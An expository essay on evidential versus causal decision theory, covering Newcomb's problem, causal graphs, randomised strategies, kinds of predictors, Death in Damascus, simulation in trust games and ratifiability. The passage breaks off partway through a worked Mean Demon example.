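# Randomised strategies and the causal ordering of logical facts in decision theory

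## Causes, evidence and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome of an action a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the agent's taking the action. CDT considers what the action would cause and holds fixed everything the action does not influence.

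The two theories agree about most everyday choices. They can disagree when something in the agent's surroundings already reflects the choice, such as a forecast of it or the decision of an exact copy of the agent. These cases become more complicated if the agent can toss a coin to decide, since a forecaster may know the odds or even the result. Another complication is that the output of a given computer program is a mathematical fact, which does not happen at a particular time, so it is unclear whether to place it before or after the decision that the program makes.

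### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, known as Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the forecasts are reliable.

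| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that this argument from dominance conflicts with the argument from conditional probability, since people who take only one box usually find the million in it. To state the conflict exactly, let *s* be a state of affairs that the agent cannot see and does not influence, *a* an action, and U(s, a) the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief.

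EDT: value of a = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

CDT: value of a = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, a)

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give slightly more general versions in which the outcome may also depend on chance. The only difference between the two theories is that evidential decision theory uses P(s | a) where causal decision theory uses P(s).

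Take a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out what that has to mean: the predictor foresaw the choice of 90 per cent of those who take one box and of 90 per cent of those who take both. (A high overall score would not do. If nearly everyone took both boxes, a predictor with no skill could earn one by always forecasting two-boxing.) EDT then yields

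one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

To apply CDT, the agent needs a probability that the opaque box is full, and uses the same probability for both actions. If it is 0.5, the expected value is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability. (The appendix to Everitt and colleagues' paper gives $500,500 for two-boxing, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the ranking.)

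The predictor's accuracy hardly matters to the conflict between EDT and CDT. EDT favours taking one box when the accuracy exceeds 0.5005, and CDT favours taking both at every accuracy. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this and notes that later writers often use 0.9.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can also accept that it would be wise to develop a one-boxing disposition beforehand, but still hold that taking both boxes is rational once the boxes are in place.

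### A causal graph of the problem

An agent needs a record of what influences what in order to hold fixed whatever its action does not influence. A Bayesian network can serve as that record. It consists of variables with arrows between some of them, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a *parent* of Y and Y is a *child* of X. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. If a chain of arrows leads from X to Y, X is *upstream* of Y and Y is *downstream* of X. In a causal reading, each arrow stands for a direct influence.

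Four variables are enough to model Newcomb's problem: T, the agent's temperament when the predictor examined it; A, the action; B, the contents of the opaque box; and M, the money the agent receives.

T → A → M

T → B → M

Suppose T has two values, "one-boxer" and "two-boxer", each with probability 0.5. The predictor reads T without error and fills the box accordingly, and the agent acts in keeping with its temperament nine times in ten. That reproduces the accuracy of 0.9. (Everitt and colleagues draw a smaller graph, with T and B merged into one hidden state.) The probability of any complete course of events is the product of the four tables:

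P(T, A, B, M) = P(T) · P(A | T) · P(B | T) · P(M | A, B)

A has no causal influence on B, but the two are correlated through T. An onlooker who sees the agent take one box should raise the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.9, but one who already knows the agent's temperament learns nothing more about the box from the action. T therefore *screens off* A from B, meaning that P(B | A, T) = P(B | T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) takes this term from Hans Reichenbach.

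Observing an action is different from imposing it. An *intervention* sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the system's other causal relationships intact. The notation for setting A to *a* is do(A = a). We calculate the effects by deleting A's own table from the product and replacing A with *a* in the remaining tables.

P(T, B, M | do(A = a)) = P(T) · P(B | T) · P(M | a, B)

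Intervening on A erases the arrow from T into A, so the probability of a full box is 0.5 given do(one box), compared with 0.9 given one box. The version of CDT that Everitt and colleagues use computes expected utility with do(a) instead of conditioning on *a*.

Education and health insurance ordinarily influence who takes a drug for high blood pressure. A randomised trial removes those influences by assigning patients the drug or a placebo by coin toss. It is harder to say whether an agent can remove the influences on its own actions by tossing a coin.

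### When the two theories can part

Put the two ways of estimating the box side by side.

P(B | a) = Σ P(T | a) · P(B | T)

P(B | do(a)) = Σ P(T) · P(B | T)

Both sums run over the values of T. If the agent already knows T, then P(T | a) equals P(T), and CDT and EDT give the same verdict. Abram Demski gives the general argument in the forum post *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. A CDT agent cuts the links from the action's parents and then conditions on the action, while an EDT agent conditions without cutting. The results can differ only if the action is evidence about a parent that the agent has not observed, and that parent also affects the payoff by some route other than the action, as T does through the box. The agent's observations are also parents of its action, but they cannot make the results differ because the agent knows their values.

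The disagreement disappears in a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal analyses. An oracle on a game show has predicted contestants' choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. It asked one contestant, a graduate student in philosophy, only whether she was one. She can see from her fellow students' scoffing at a one-boxer that they overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. She has in effect observed T, and EDT now recommends taking both boxes, for $1,000 instead of nothing. Neal concludes that she does not face a genuine Newcomb problem.

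The hidden parent can also create a problem for EDT. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. An agent is handed a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause infection, but infected people pet kittens more often, so petting is evidence of infection. EDT therefore advises against petting the kitten, while CDT recommends it. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by which agent ends up with more utility. By that test, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails here, so they conclude that neither can be the final answer. A committed two-boxer would reject this scoring of Newcomb's problem, arguing that two-boxers get the most they could from the boxes in front of them. The kitten case is less contested, though one may ask why an agent that already feels its fondness for cats would need to pet one to learn of it. Later arguments develop this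 question through *ratifiability*, the requirement that a choice still look best to an agent who knows it is making that choice.

### Mixed strategies and actions of probability zero

An agent can choose a *mixed strategy* instead of a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions from which the agent draws the action it performs, for instance "one box with probability 0.8, both with probability 0.2". A graph then needs two nodes instead of one, a decision node D for the mixed strategy and an action node A for the action drawn, with an arrow from D to A.

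Neal gives an example of how much the extra node can change. Suppose every participant randomises, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, but cannot foresee any single draw, forecasts one box for everyone in the 0.8 group and both boxes for the rest, and is right 80 per cent of the time. A participant who knows that she has settled on 0.8 can infer that the million is in the box, whichever way her draw comes out. D screens off A from the box, so her action gives her no further evidence about its contents, even though the predictor is as accurate as before. For her, EDT therefore agrees with CDT that taking both boxes is better than taking one, by $1,000.

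The example assumes that nobody can foresee the random draw and that the predictor does not penalise randomising. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, but Neal finds this unmotivated. One can also imagine predictors with access to the random result itself.

Mixed strategies have a second use, which comes from the definition of conditional probability:

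P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

The ratio exists only when P(a) is not zero. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes gives one-boxing probability zero, so its estimate of the value of one-boxing becomes zero divided by zero. EDT then assigns one-boxing no value, rather than a low one, and the agent cannot compare it with two-boxing. The CDT formula involves no such division. As Demski remarks, a CDT agent can fall back on its knowledge of how the problem is built, though it must get that knowledge from somewhere, and it cannot use experience to fill in the table row for an action it never takes.

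The simplest remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent takes every action with at least some small probability ε. In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, only actions with the highest expected utility may have a probability above ε. The expected loss can be small. If two-boxing is better by $1,000, an agent that one-boxes one time in a hundred loses $10 on average. Designers usually add exploration so that an agent can learn, but Demski's agent already knows the structure of its problem and explores only to keep the conditional expectations well defined. He suspects that a weaker condition would be enough: the agent stays uncertain about its action, with probabilities that may shrink towards zero but never reach it.

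### Facts that a program has not yet worked out

Everitt and colleagues adopt a condition of that weaker kind. Their agent follows a deterministic policy, but its model of the world, which includes a model of itself, must assign every action a positive probability. These requirements can be consistent if the agent has not had time to calculate which action its policy selects.

Imagine a program that receives a description of Newcomb's problem, computes for a minute, and prints "one" or "both". Its code and input determine the output before it runs, and anyone with enough patience could work it out by hand. Until the calculation ends, though, the program can reasonably treat both outputs as possible. The output is a *logical fact*, meaning that logic or computation alone settles it, and the program's ignorance of it is *logical uncertainty*. Neal gives an everyday example in which you decide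 to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You know the number, but until you add the digits, the result is as uncertain to you as a coin toss. A predictor who also knows the number can add them before you do.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of ignorance, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that is certain of arithmetic and of its own source code must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, including what it is about to do. It would then assign probability zero to every other action, and EDT would again have to divide by zero to evaluate those actions.

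Logical facts can also link events that do not causally affect each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are copies of one deterministic program with the same input, one computation fixes both moves, so the copies always make the same move. Everitt and colleagues note that their causal graphs omit this link because it is not causal.

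One could draw it in anyway, by adding a node for the output of the shared algorithm with arrows to everything that depends on it. *Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares what happens when the agent performs the do-operation at different places:

- On the action itself, the agent cuts its link with the forecast and takes both boxes.
- On its physical innards, which the predictor scanned, the agent takes one box, because different innards would have led to a different forecast. It still defects against a distant copy that its innards do not physically affect.
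- On the output of its algorithm, the agent takes one box and also cooperates with the copy, since the forecast and the copy's move both lie downstream of that node.

Functional decision theory builds on the last of these. All three agents use the same rule for interventions. Their advice differs because they draw the graph differently and cut it at different nodes. The rules for computing with a graph do not determine where a logical fact belongs in it.

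An agent can seemingly avoid the difficulty by randomising. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it seems to do to itself what the medical researchers do to their patients, making its action independent of its temperament, its source code and any other prior cause. This works only if nothing else is correlated with the coin. The remaining questions are what in the agent's surroundings may be correlated with its random draw, and whether any such thing causes the action or is caused by it.

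## What a predictor can know about a random choice

How much randomising protects an agent from prediction depends on what the predictor foresees. A *method predictor* foresees only that the agent will randomise. An *odds predictor* also foresees the probabilities, such as a 0.8 probability of taking one box. A *result predictor* foresees the outcome of the draw. In the graph with a decision node D and an action node A, an odds predictor's forecast depends on D alone, while a result predictor's forecast always matches A. A method predictor is enough for Nozick's stipulation that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises.

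The forum post *How to formalize predictors* classifies predictors slightly differently. It lists three things the predictor might learn if the player flips a coin in Newcomb's problem: the exact odds, a forecast drawn separately at the same odds as the player's decision, or a forecast guaranteed to match that decision. A predictor that learns the exact odds is an odds predictor, and one that gets the guaranteed forecast is a result predictor. One that gets a separate draw is a weaker odds predictor, because it has a single sample instead of the odds themselves. The post has no counterpart to the method predictor.

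Let p be the probability with which Bob takes one box. His average winnings are then:

| What the predictor learns | When it fills the box | Bob's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A separate draw at Bob's odds | The draw says "one box" | $1,000,000 · p + $1,000 · (1 − p) |
| The result of Bob's own draw | Bob will take one box | $1,000,000 · p + $1,000 · (1 − p) |
| The exact odds | p is above zero | $1,000,000 + $1,000 · (1 − p), but $1,000 if p = 0 |

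The first two rows have the same average, which is highest at p = 1, but they differ in what Bob can learn from his own action. If the predictor draws separately, Bob may leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. In that case, once he knows p, he learns nothing more about the box from his action, so D screens off A from the box. If the forecast always matches, he can infer the contents of the box from his action even when he knows p, so D does not screen off A from the box.

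The third row uses a rule from the post, "fill the box unless the probability of two-boxing is exactly 1". Bob gains by lowering p, his probability of one-boxing, from 0.01 to 0.001, and gains again at 0.0001, but at zero he loses the million, so no value of p is best. The post counts this as a reason against giving the predictor exact odds, and adds that doing so makes the game tree enormous. One commenter replied that a decision theory need only rank the available options correctly, and that some problems may have no best option.

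The post argues for the separate draw because it lets the modeller remove the predictor and treat the forecast as another occasion on which Bob decides, with Bob unable to tell the occasions apart. The predictor also doesn't need to foresee every source of randomness Bob might use.

### Whether Newcomb's problem allows a coin

Neal likens Nozick's penalty for randomising to a rule that empties the box for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But letting participants randomise changes what the predictor's accuracy means. In Neal's example, participants one-box with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and someone who has settled on 0.8 already knows the forecast. For her, the predictor is 0.8 accurate only overall, but EDT's argument for one-boxing requires that accuracy for each action separately. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for problems with unpredictable randomising, which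 requires only that the overall chance of a correct prediction equal the advertised accuracy.

He also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule that the predictor fills the box with probability p if the participant will one-box with probability p. This gives the same probabilities as the post's separate draw. EDT still recommends p = 1 and CDT still recommends p = 0, but the forecast matches the action with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half for a fair coin.

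A predictor that draws several times learns the odds approximately. Neal works out a version in which it simulates the participant's thoughts three times, with a fresh random draw each time, and follows the majority. If everyone one-boxes with probability p, the chance q of a full box and the participant's average winnings u are

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

u = $1,000,000 · q + $1,000 · (1 − p)

The best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than certain one-boxing. This is because a single simulation that takes both boxes cannot change the majority, while the real participant collects an extra $1,000 whenever the draw comes out as "both".

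Neal assumes that the simulations are conscious and that nobody can tell from the inside whether they are the real participant or one of the three copies. The advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is then

−¼ · $1,000 + ¾ · 2p(1 − p) · $1,000,000

With probability 1/4, the participant is real and loses $1,000 by taking one box. With probability 3/4, the participant is a simulation, and its choice matters if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the expected gain from taking one box to zero gives the same p. CDT and EDT agree on this value because the participant's beliefs about the other instances depend on the known odds and not on the result of the draw.

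The eight cents would be a larger sum under a sharper rule. If an odds predictor filled the box whenever p was at least one half, someone who tossed a fair coin would receive $1,000,500 on average.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the agent profits if the predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, the agent dies if the forecast is correct. While in Damascus, the agent meets Death and learns that they have an appointment the next day, either there or in Aleppo. Death chose the city long ago by predicting where the agent would be, and the agent survives if it is in the other one. As the article *Death in Damascus* observes, an agent that sees itself deciding to stay concludes that it would be safe in Aleppo, and one that sees itself deciding to flee concludes that it would be safe in Damascus.

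Suppose the agent tosses a coin that sends it to Aleppo with probability p. If Death is a method predictor, he has to pick a city on other grounds. With p at 0.5, the agent has an even chance of surviving wherever Death waits. With p at 0.9, its chance of surviving is 0.9 if Death is in Damascus and 0.1 if he is in Aleppo.

If Death knows only the odds, he goes to the likelier city, and the agent survives with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The weighted coin now gives the agent only a 0.1 chance of survival. (If Death instead chose his city by a separate draw at the same odds, the chance would be 2p(1 − p), or 0.18.) The fair coin still gives a chance of one half, the highest of any coin. But if Death knows the result of the toss, he waits in the city where the coin will send the agent, and the agent dies whatever the odds.

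### Paying for the coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) puts a price on the coin. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin for the agent, with heads for Aleppo and tails for Damascus. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept but not how the coin will land. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs, with 10 for survival, 0 for death and Δ for the fee:

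| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

If x is the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo, CDT values going to Aleppo at 10(1 − x), staying at 10x and tossing at 5 − Δ. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and tossing is never best while the fee Δ is above zero. EDT conditions on the choice. Given a near-perfect predictor, each city is worth almost nothing and the toss is worth 5 − Δ, so EDT recommends paying any fee up to nearly 5, half the value of the agent's life. Ahmed holds that paying is the only rational choice and that CDT is therefore false.

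It is less clear what CDT does recommend. Leaning towards either city makes that city look worse, so on the usual causalist accounts of deliberation the agent ends up exactly undecided between the two, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Harper described such an agent as having reasoned itself into being a chance device. If it can do that, it gets the coin's benefit without paying. Lu adds that an agent that can't do this could randomise by tossing the penny it would have paid the merchant.

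The comparison between the theories therefore depends on whether Death foresees how the agent breaks the tie. A post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, also called *Dicing with death*, goes through the combinations. The scores are average payoffs, with the fee written as d:

| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can he foresee the tie-break? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − d |
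| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − d |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

EDT scores lower in the first two rows only because the free tie-break is not one of its options. If the agent can choose an internal toss, EDT chooses it and also scores 5.

Ahmed's case is the third row. The score of 0 for CDT there assumes that the agent settles into indecision, and the post argues that it would not. An undecided agent expects to die, so going to either city or tossing the coin looks better than staying undecided. But an agent sure of tossing the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and would rather save the fee and go straight to Aleppo. CDT then endorses no choice and no state of indecision. The post admits that this is awkward but finds it less absurd than it sounds. If using the coin meant losing both arms, an agent confident that it would use the coin would see that walking to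 Aleppo offers the same chance of survival with its arms still attached. The post suggests that decision theory may have nothing to recommend here, or may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. Settling on the coin has the highest expected utility of these states.

Lu instead objects to the set-up. He considers two ways Death might know the outcome of the agent's deliberation but not how the coin will land. Death might extrapolate from the agent's past, but the agent has never faced this choice before. Or Death might simulate the agent's reasoning, but this would show only that the agent is evenly balanced between the cities, because what happens next looks random even to the agent.

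Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. If the keeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, the gadget is clearly worth using. If he picks his side as the kicker walks on and then closes his eyes, Lu says the gadget brings only a scar. He thinks people who would pay the merchant are picturing the watchful keeper, when Death is like the keeper who has already closed his eyes. But an evidentialist can accept the comparison and reply that this keeper still stops 99 shots in 100 with his eyes closed, while kickers who use the gadget score half the time. The second penalty therefore repeats the original disagreement without settling it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts Ahmed's case as a counterexample and uses it to argue for functional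 decision theory, on the ground that CDT considers too few of the ways the world might depend on the choice.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem adds a bet. In the first stage, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses a variant he calls Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, which adds the option of tossing a fair coin in the first stage. The last two rows below apply only to this variant and give averages over the toss.

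| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

In the version without a coin, with a predictor that is 80 per cent accurate, a CDT agent that chooses a whole plan in advance never bets on "right". "Both boxes, bet 'wrong'" beats "one box, bet 'right'" by $50 in either column, and "one box, bet 'wrong'" beats "both boxes, bet 'right'" by the same amount. But after the first stage, the agent thinks the forecast is 80 per cent likely to be right, so a bet on "right" has an expected gain of $5.

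Neal focuses on the choice between the two remaining plans. One pays $75 whatever the forecast, and the other pays $175 or loses $25. They are equally good if the agent gives the forecast "one box" a probability of one half. Leaning towards taking both boxes pushes that probability below one half, which makes taking one box look better. Leaning towards one box has the opposite effect.

To find out where such reasoning ends, Neal imagines a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. After hours of deliberation a bell announces the last ten minutes, and whatever the display shows at some unknown moment within them becomes the choice. If q is the agent's probability of ending on one box, R the accuracy and s the agent's probability that the forecast was "one box", then

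s = (2R − 1) · q + (1 − R)

A CDT agent switches to "2" whenever s rises above one half and switches back whenever s falls below it. It ends up pressing the button every so often and leaving the display on "1" half the time. With $40 in the transparent box and R = 0.8, the agent would settle at s = 0.3 and q = 1/6. Because the agent does not know when the clock will stop, its choice is random from its own point of view. Neal concludes that CDT reasoning can itself produce mental randomisation, so forbidding randomisation in this problem would also forbid CDT.

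Neal argues that if nobody can foresee when the agent will press the button, the choice is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Any prediction would then be right half the time, so accuracy above 0.75 would be impossible for agents of this sort. A predictor might reach that accuracy in the ordinary Newcomb problem by using statistics about people's backgrounds, but here it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. Neal doubts that any simulation could follow so unstable a process. If one could, he finds that CDT and EDT would both recommend taking one box and betting on "right", worth about $125. His argument depends on the agent being like a human, whose button presses vary with stray thoughts and an uncomfortable chair.

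Schwarz's predictor infallibly foresees whether the agent will take one box, take both or toss, but not how the coin will land. If the agent chooses a single plan for both stages, "toss, bet 'wrong'" is now the only stable choice. An agent that intends to toss thinks both forecasts equally likely, so this plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more. If the agent intends any other plan, it comes to prefer a different one. For instance, if it intends to take one box and bet on "right", it becomes sure that the forecast was "one box" and would prefer the $175.

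The agent does better when it chooses stage by stage. In the second stage, having taken one box, it is sure that the predictor foresaw this and bets on "right". In the first stage it knows that it will bet this way, so it compares only the two plans that end in that bet. If it intends to take one box, it expects the predictor to have foreseen this, and one-boxing pays $125 against $25 for taking both. Taking both boxes is also stable, since an agent that intends it expects $25 from going ahead and a loss of $75 from switching to one box. The version of CDT that picks the best stable option takes one box and gets $125. Schwarz explains that extra control costs the agent $50 on average because an agent that can bind its later bet cannot rationally intend to one-box, so the predictor gives it a full box only half the time. Whatever the box contains, this agent's plan does at least as well as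 the stage-by-stage choices. Both yield $125 if the box is full, but if it is empty the plan yields $25 and the stage-by-stage choices lose $75.

Neal and Schwarz measure the predictor's accuracy differently. Schwarz's predictor is infallible about D, but when the agent tosses a coin, it is right about A only half the time. Neal requires the predictor to predict A with accuracy R, which is impossible if the agent breaks ties unpredictably.

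The difference matters in a case of Dmitri Gallow's, discussed in the comments under Schwarz's post. An agent picks box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the cycle. The predictor leaves the box it expects the agent to end up with empty, puts $100 in the next box, and puts a bill charging the agent $100 in the one after that. If the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will end up choosing, the next box always looks $100 better than the one the agent has, and CDT recommends paying the $60. If the predictor cannot foresee this, each box is worth nothing on average, and Schwarz thinks the agent should keep the one it has.

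### Paying to simulate an opponent

Prediction usually takes resources, and the person being predicted may prepare for it. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a game in which Bob sends a robot to play against Alice. The robot can play any mixed strategy. Alice can choose to simulate the robot and then make her best reply, but simulating lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns the robot's probabilities, which makes her an odds predictor. With *pure-strategy simulation*, she learns the move it will make, which makes her a result predictor.

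Suppose Bob's robot plays each move in rock-paper-scissors with probability one third. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help Alice predict its move, but pure-strategy simulation lets her win every round. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots that each play only one move, either kind of simulation reveals the move, because he has already picked the robot when Alice simulates it.

The central example is a trust game. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 or walk out. If she lends and the robot cooperates, both make $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Without simulation, Bob's best robot always defects, so Alice walks out. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Earlier work by Kovařík and others showed that if Alice can simulate the robot for $2,000, pure-strategy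 simulation creates an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, Bob sometimes sends a defecting robot, and both do better than without simulation.

Mixed-strategy simulation brings no such improvement. In thousands of dollars, trusting a robot that cooperates with probability c is worth

20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100

to Alice. If Bob's robot always cooperates, he will want to replace it with one that cooperates 99 times in 100, since Alice would still trust it after simulating. At c = 0.85 she only just recovers her $2,000. But once she has paid, the money is gone whatever she does, so she will trust any robot down to c = 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. Bob goes that far, and simulating no longer pays for itself. Alice is left with blind trust or walking out, as in the original game, and she walks out.

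The outcome changes if Alice can also trust Bob partially without his robot being able to detect it. Under partial trust, each player earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Her expected gain, in thousands of dollars, is 35c − 25, where c is the probability that the robot cooperates. This is more than she expects from full trust once c falls below 75/85, or about 88 per cent. Bob prefers full trust, so he does not lower c past that point. In the resulting equilibrium, he usually sends a robot that cooperates with 88 per cent probability and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice either simulates the robot or gives partial trust without simulating it. If simulation is cheap enough, both profit.

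Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never helps in games where the robot sees Alice's move before acting, as it does in the basic trust game. It can help in games where she can vary how much she trusts the robot, and in some games that combine trust with a need to coordinate. It can also beat pure-strategy simulation when the simulated party will cooperate only if it keeps some privacy. Giving the predictor more knowledge therefore doesn't always help the players or always hurt them. Deciding whether it benefits both players in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

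### True chance and computed bits

A commenter on *How to formalize predictors* answers the objection that nobody can foresee a truly random event, and that a problem with a result predictor is therefore impossible or unfair, with a ranking of predictors by power. A mind reader knows only what the agent knows, so it has the odds before the flip and the result after it. A Laplacian demon, which can calculate the motion of the agent's hand and the air currents, foresees an ordinary coin but not one driven by quantum randomness. Only a demiurge that has already watched the whole history of the universe, and is now replaying it, foresees both. The objection is sound for quantum coins and predictors within the physical world, but for ordinary coins it shows only that prediction is difficult. Another commenter responded with a joke to the post's complaint that a guaranteed match makes the predictor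 work too hard. He then conceded that it is easy to build agents that nobody could realistically predict against their will, though he still wanted a theory that does not depend on this ability.

The charge of unfairness fits some predictors better than others. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a "Frustrator" that detects mixed strategies and punishes them severely, so an agent's payoff depends on how it chose as well as what it did. A Death who foresees how the coin lands doesn't punish randomising itself. An agent that goes to Aleppo meets him there whether or not it flipped a coin to decide. Lu objects more generally that one can always invent a demon that punishes anyone who deliberates as a causal decision theorist, and that CDT isn't to blame for the bad situation such a demon creates.

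Computer programs weaken the impossibility objection further, because most of their "random" numbers come from a *pseudorandom generator*, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting number, the *seed*, into a long run of bits that look random. Anyone with the procedure and the seed can compute the same bits, even before the program does. Suppose a program goes to Aleppo if its next bit is 1. If it will take that bit from electronic noise after Death has written his appointment, Death can learn only the odds from a copy of its code, and the program survives half the time. If it will compute the bit from a seed already in its memory, the bit is a logical fact even before the program works it out. Death can then predict the bit by copying the seed along with the code, so the program dies.

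This also answers Lu's argument that a simulation of the agent would stop at the even balance between the two cities. If the agent breaks the tie by a further computation, a sufficiently complete simulation also performs that computation. The agent's uncertainty about the result does not show that Death is uncertain too. And if two copies of a program use the same seed at the same point, their draws agree, so the shared seed connects their actions in addition to the chosen probabilities. To benefit from a coin, a program therefore has to keep its seed secret or draw its bits from a source that nobody else can compute.

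## Choosing a mixed strategy while knowing one's own choice

An agent learns something by settling on a choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that becomes sure it will take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty. Richard Jeffrey based a test on this in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). A decision is *ratifiable* if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent thinks it would have after finally deciding on that act. Jeffrey had accepted that EDT sometimes gives wrong advice, and he hoped this test would correct it from within his own system.

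Jeffrey left the test informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives it a formal definition, which needs a list of states *s* that the agent does not influence. Causal judgement therefore returns in the choice of that list. For an agent that has learned it will do A, the utility of an act B is

U(B | A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · U(s, B)

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The probabilities are those of an agent about to do A, while the payoffs are those of B. U(A | A) is simply EDT's value for A.

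In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, an agent that knows it will take one box values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that knows it will take both boxes values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000.

Skyrms proves that a causal decision theorist can safely aim for a ratifiable act. If an act stays ratifiable for some time up to the choice, and the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously during deliberation, CDT rates that act highest at the moment of choice. He also proves that an agent that knows it will maximise causal expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, is already sure that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent gives one-boxing probability zero from the outset, so EDT cannot evaluate it.

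### A mixture against a mean demon

Some problems have no ratifiable act. Skyrms's example is a Mean Demon that punishes the agent whenever it has predicted the act correctly. The game resembles matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, but with unequal stakes.

| | Demon foresaw act 1 | Demon foresaw act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
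| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

An agent sure of either act would rather do the other. Now let it do act 1 with probability p, and suppose that the demon is an odds predictor that draws its forecast separately at the same odds. For an agent that knows p, the acts are worth

act 1: −50p

act 2: −100(1 − p)

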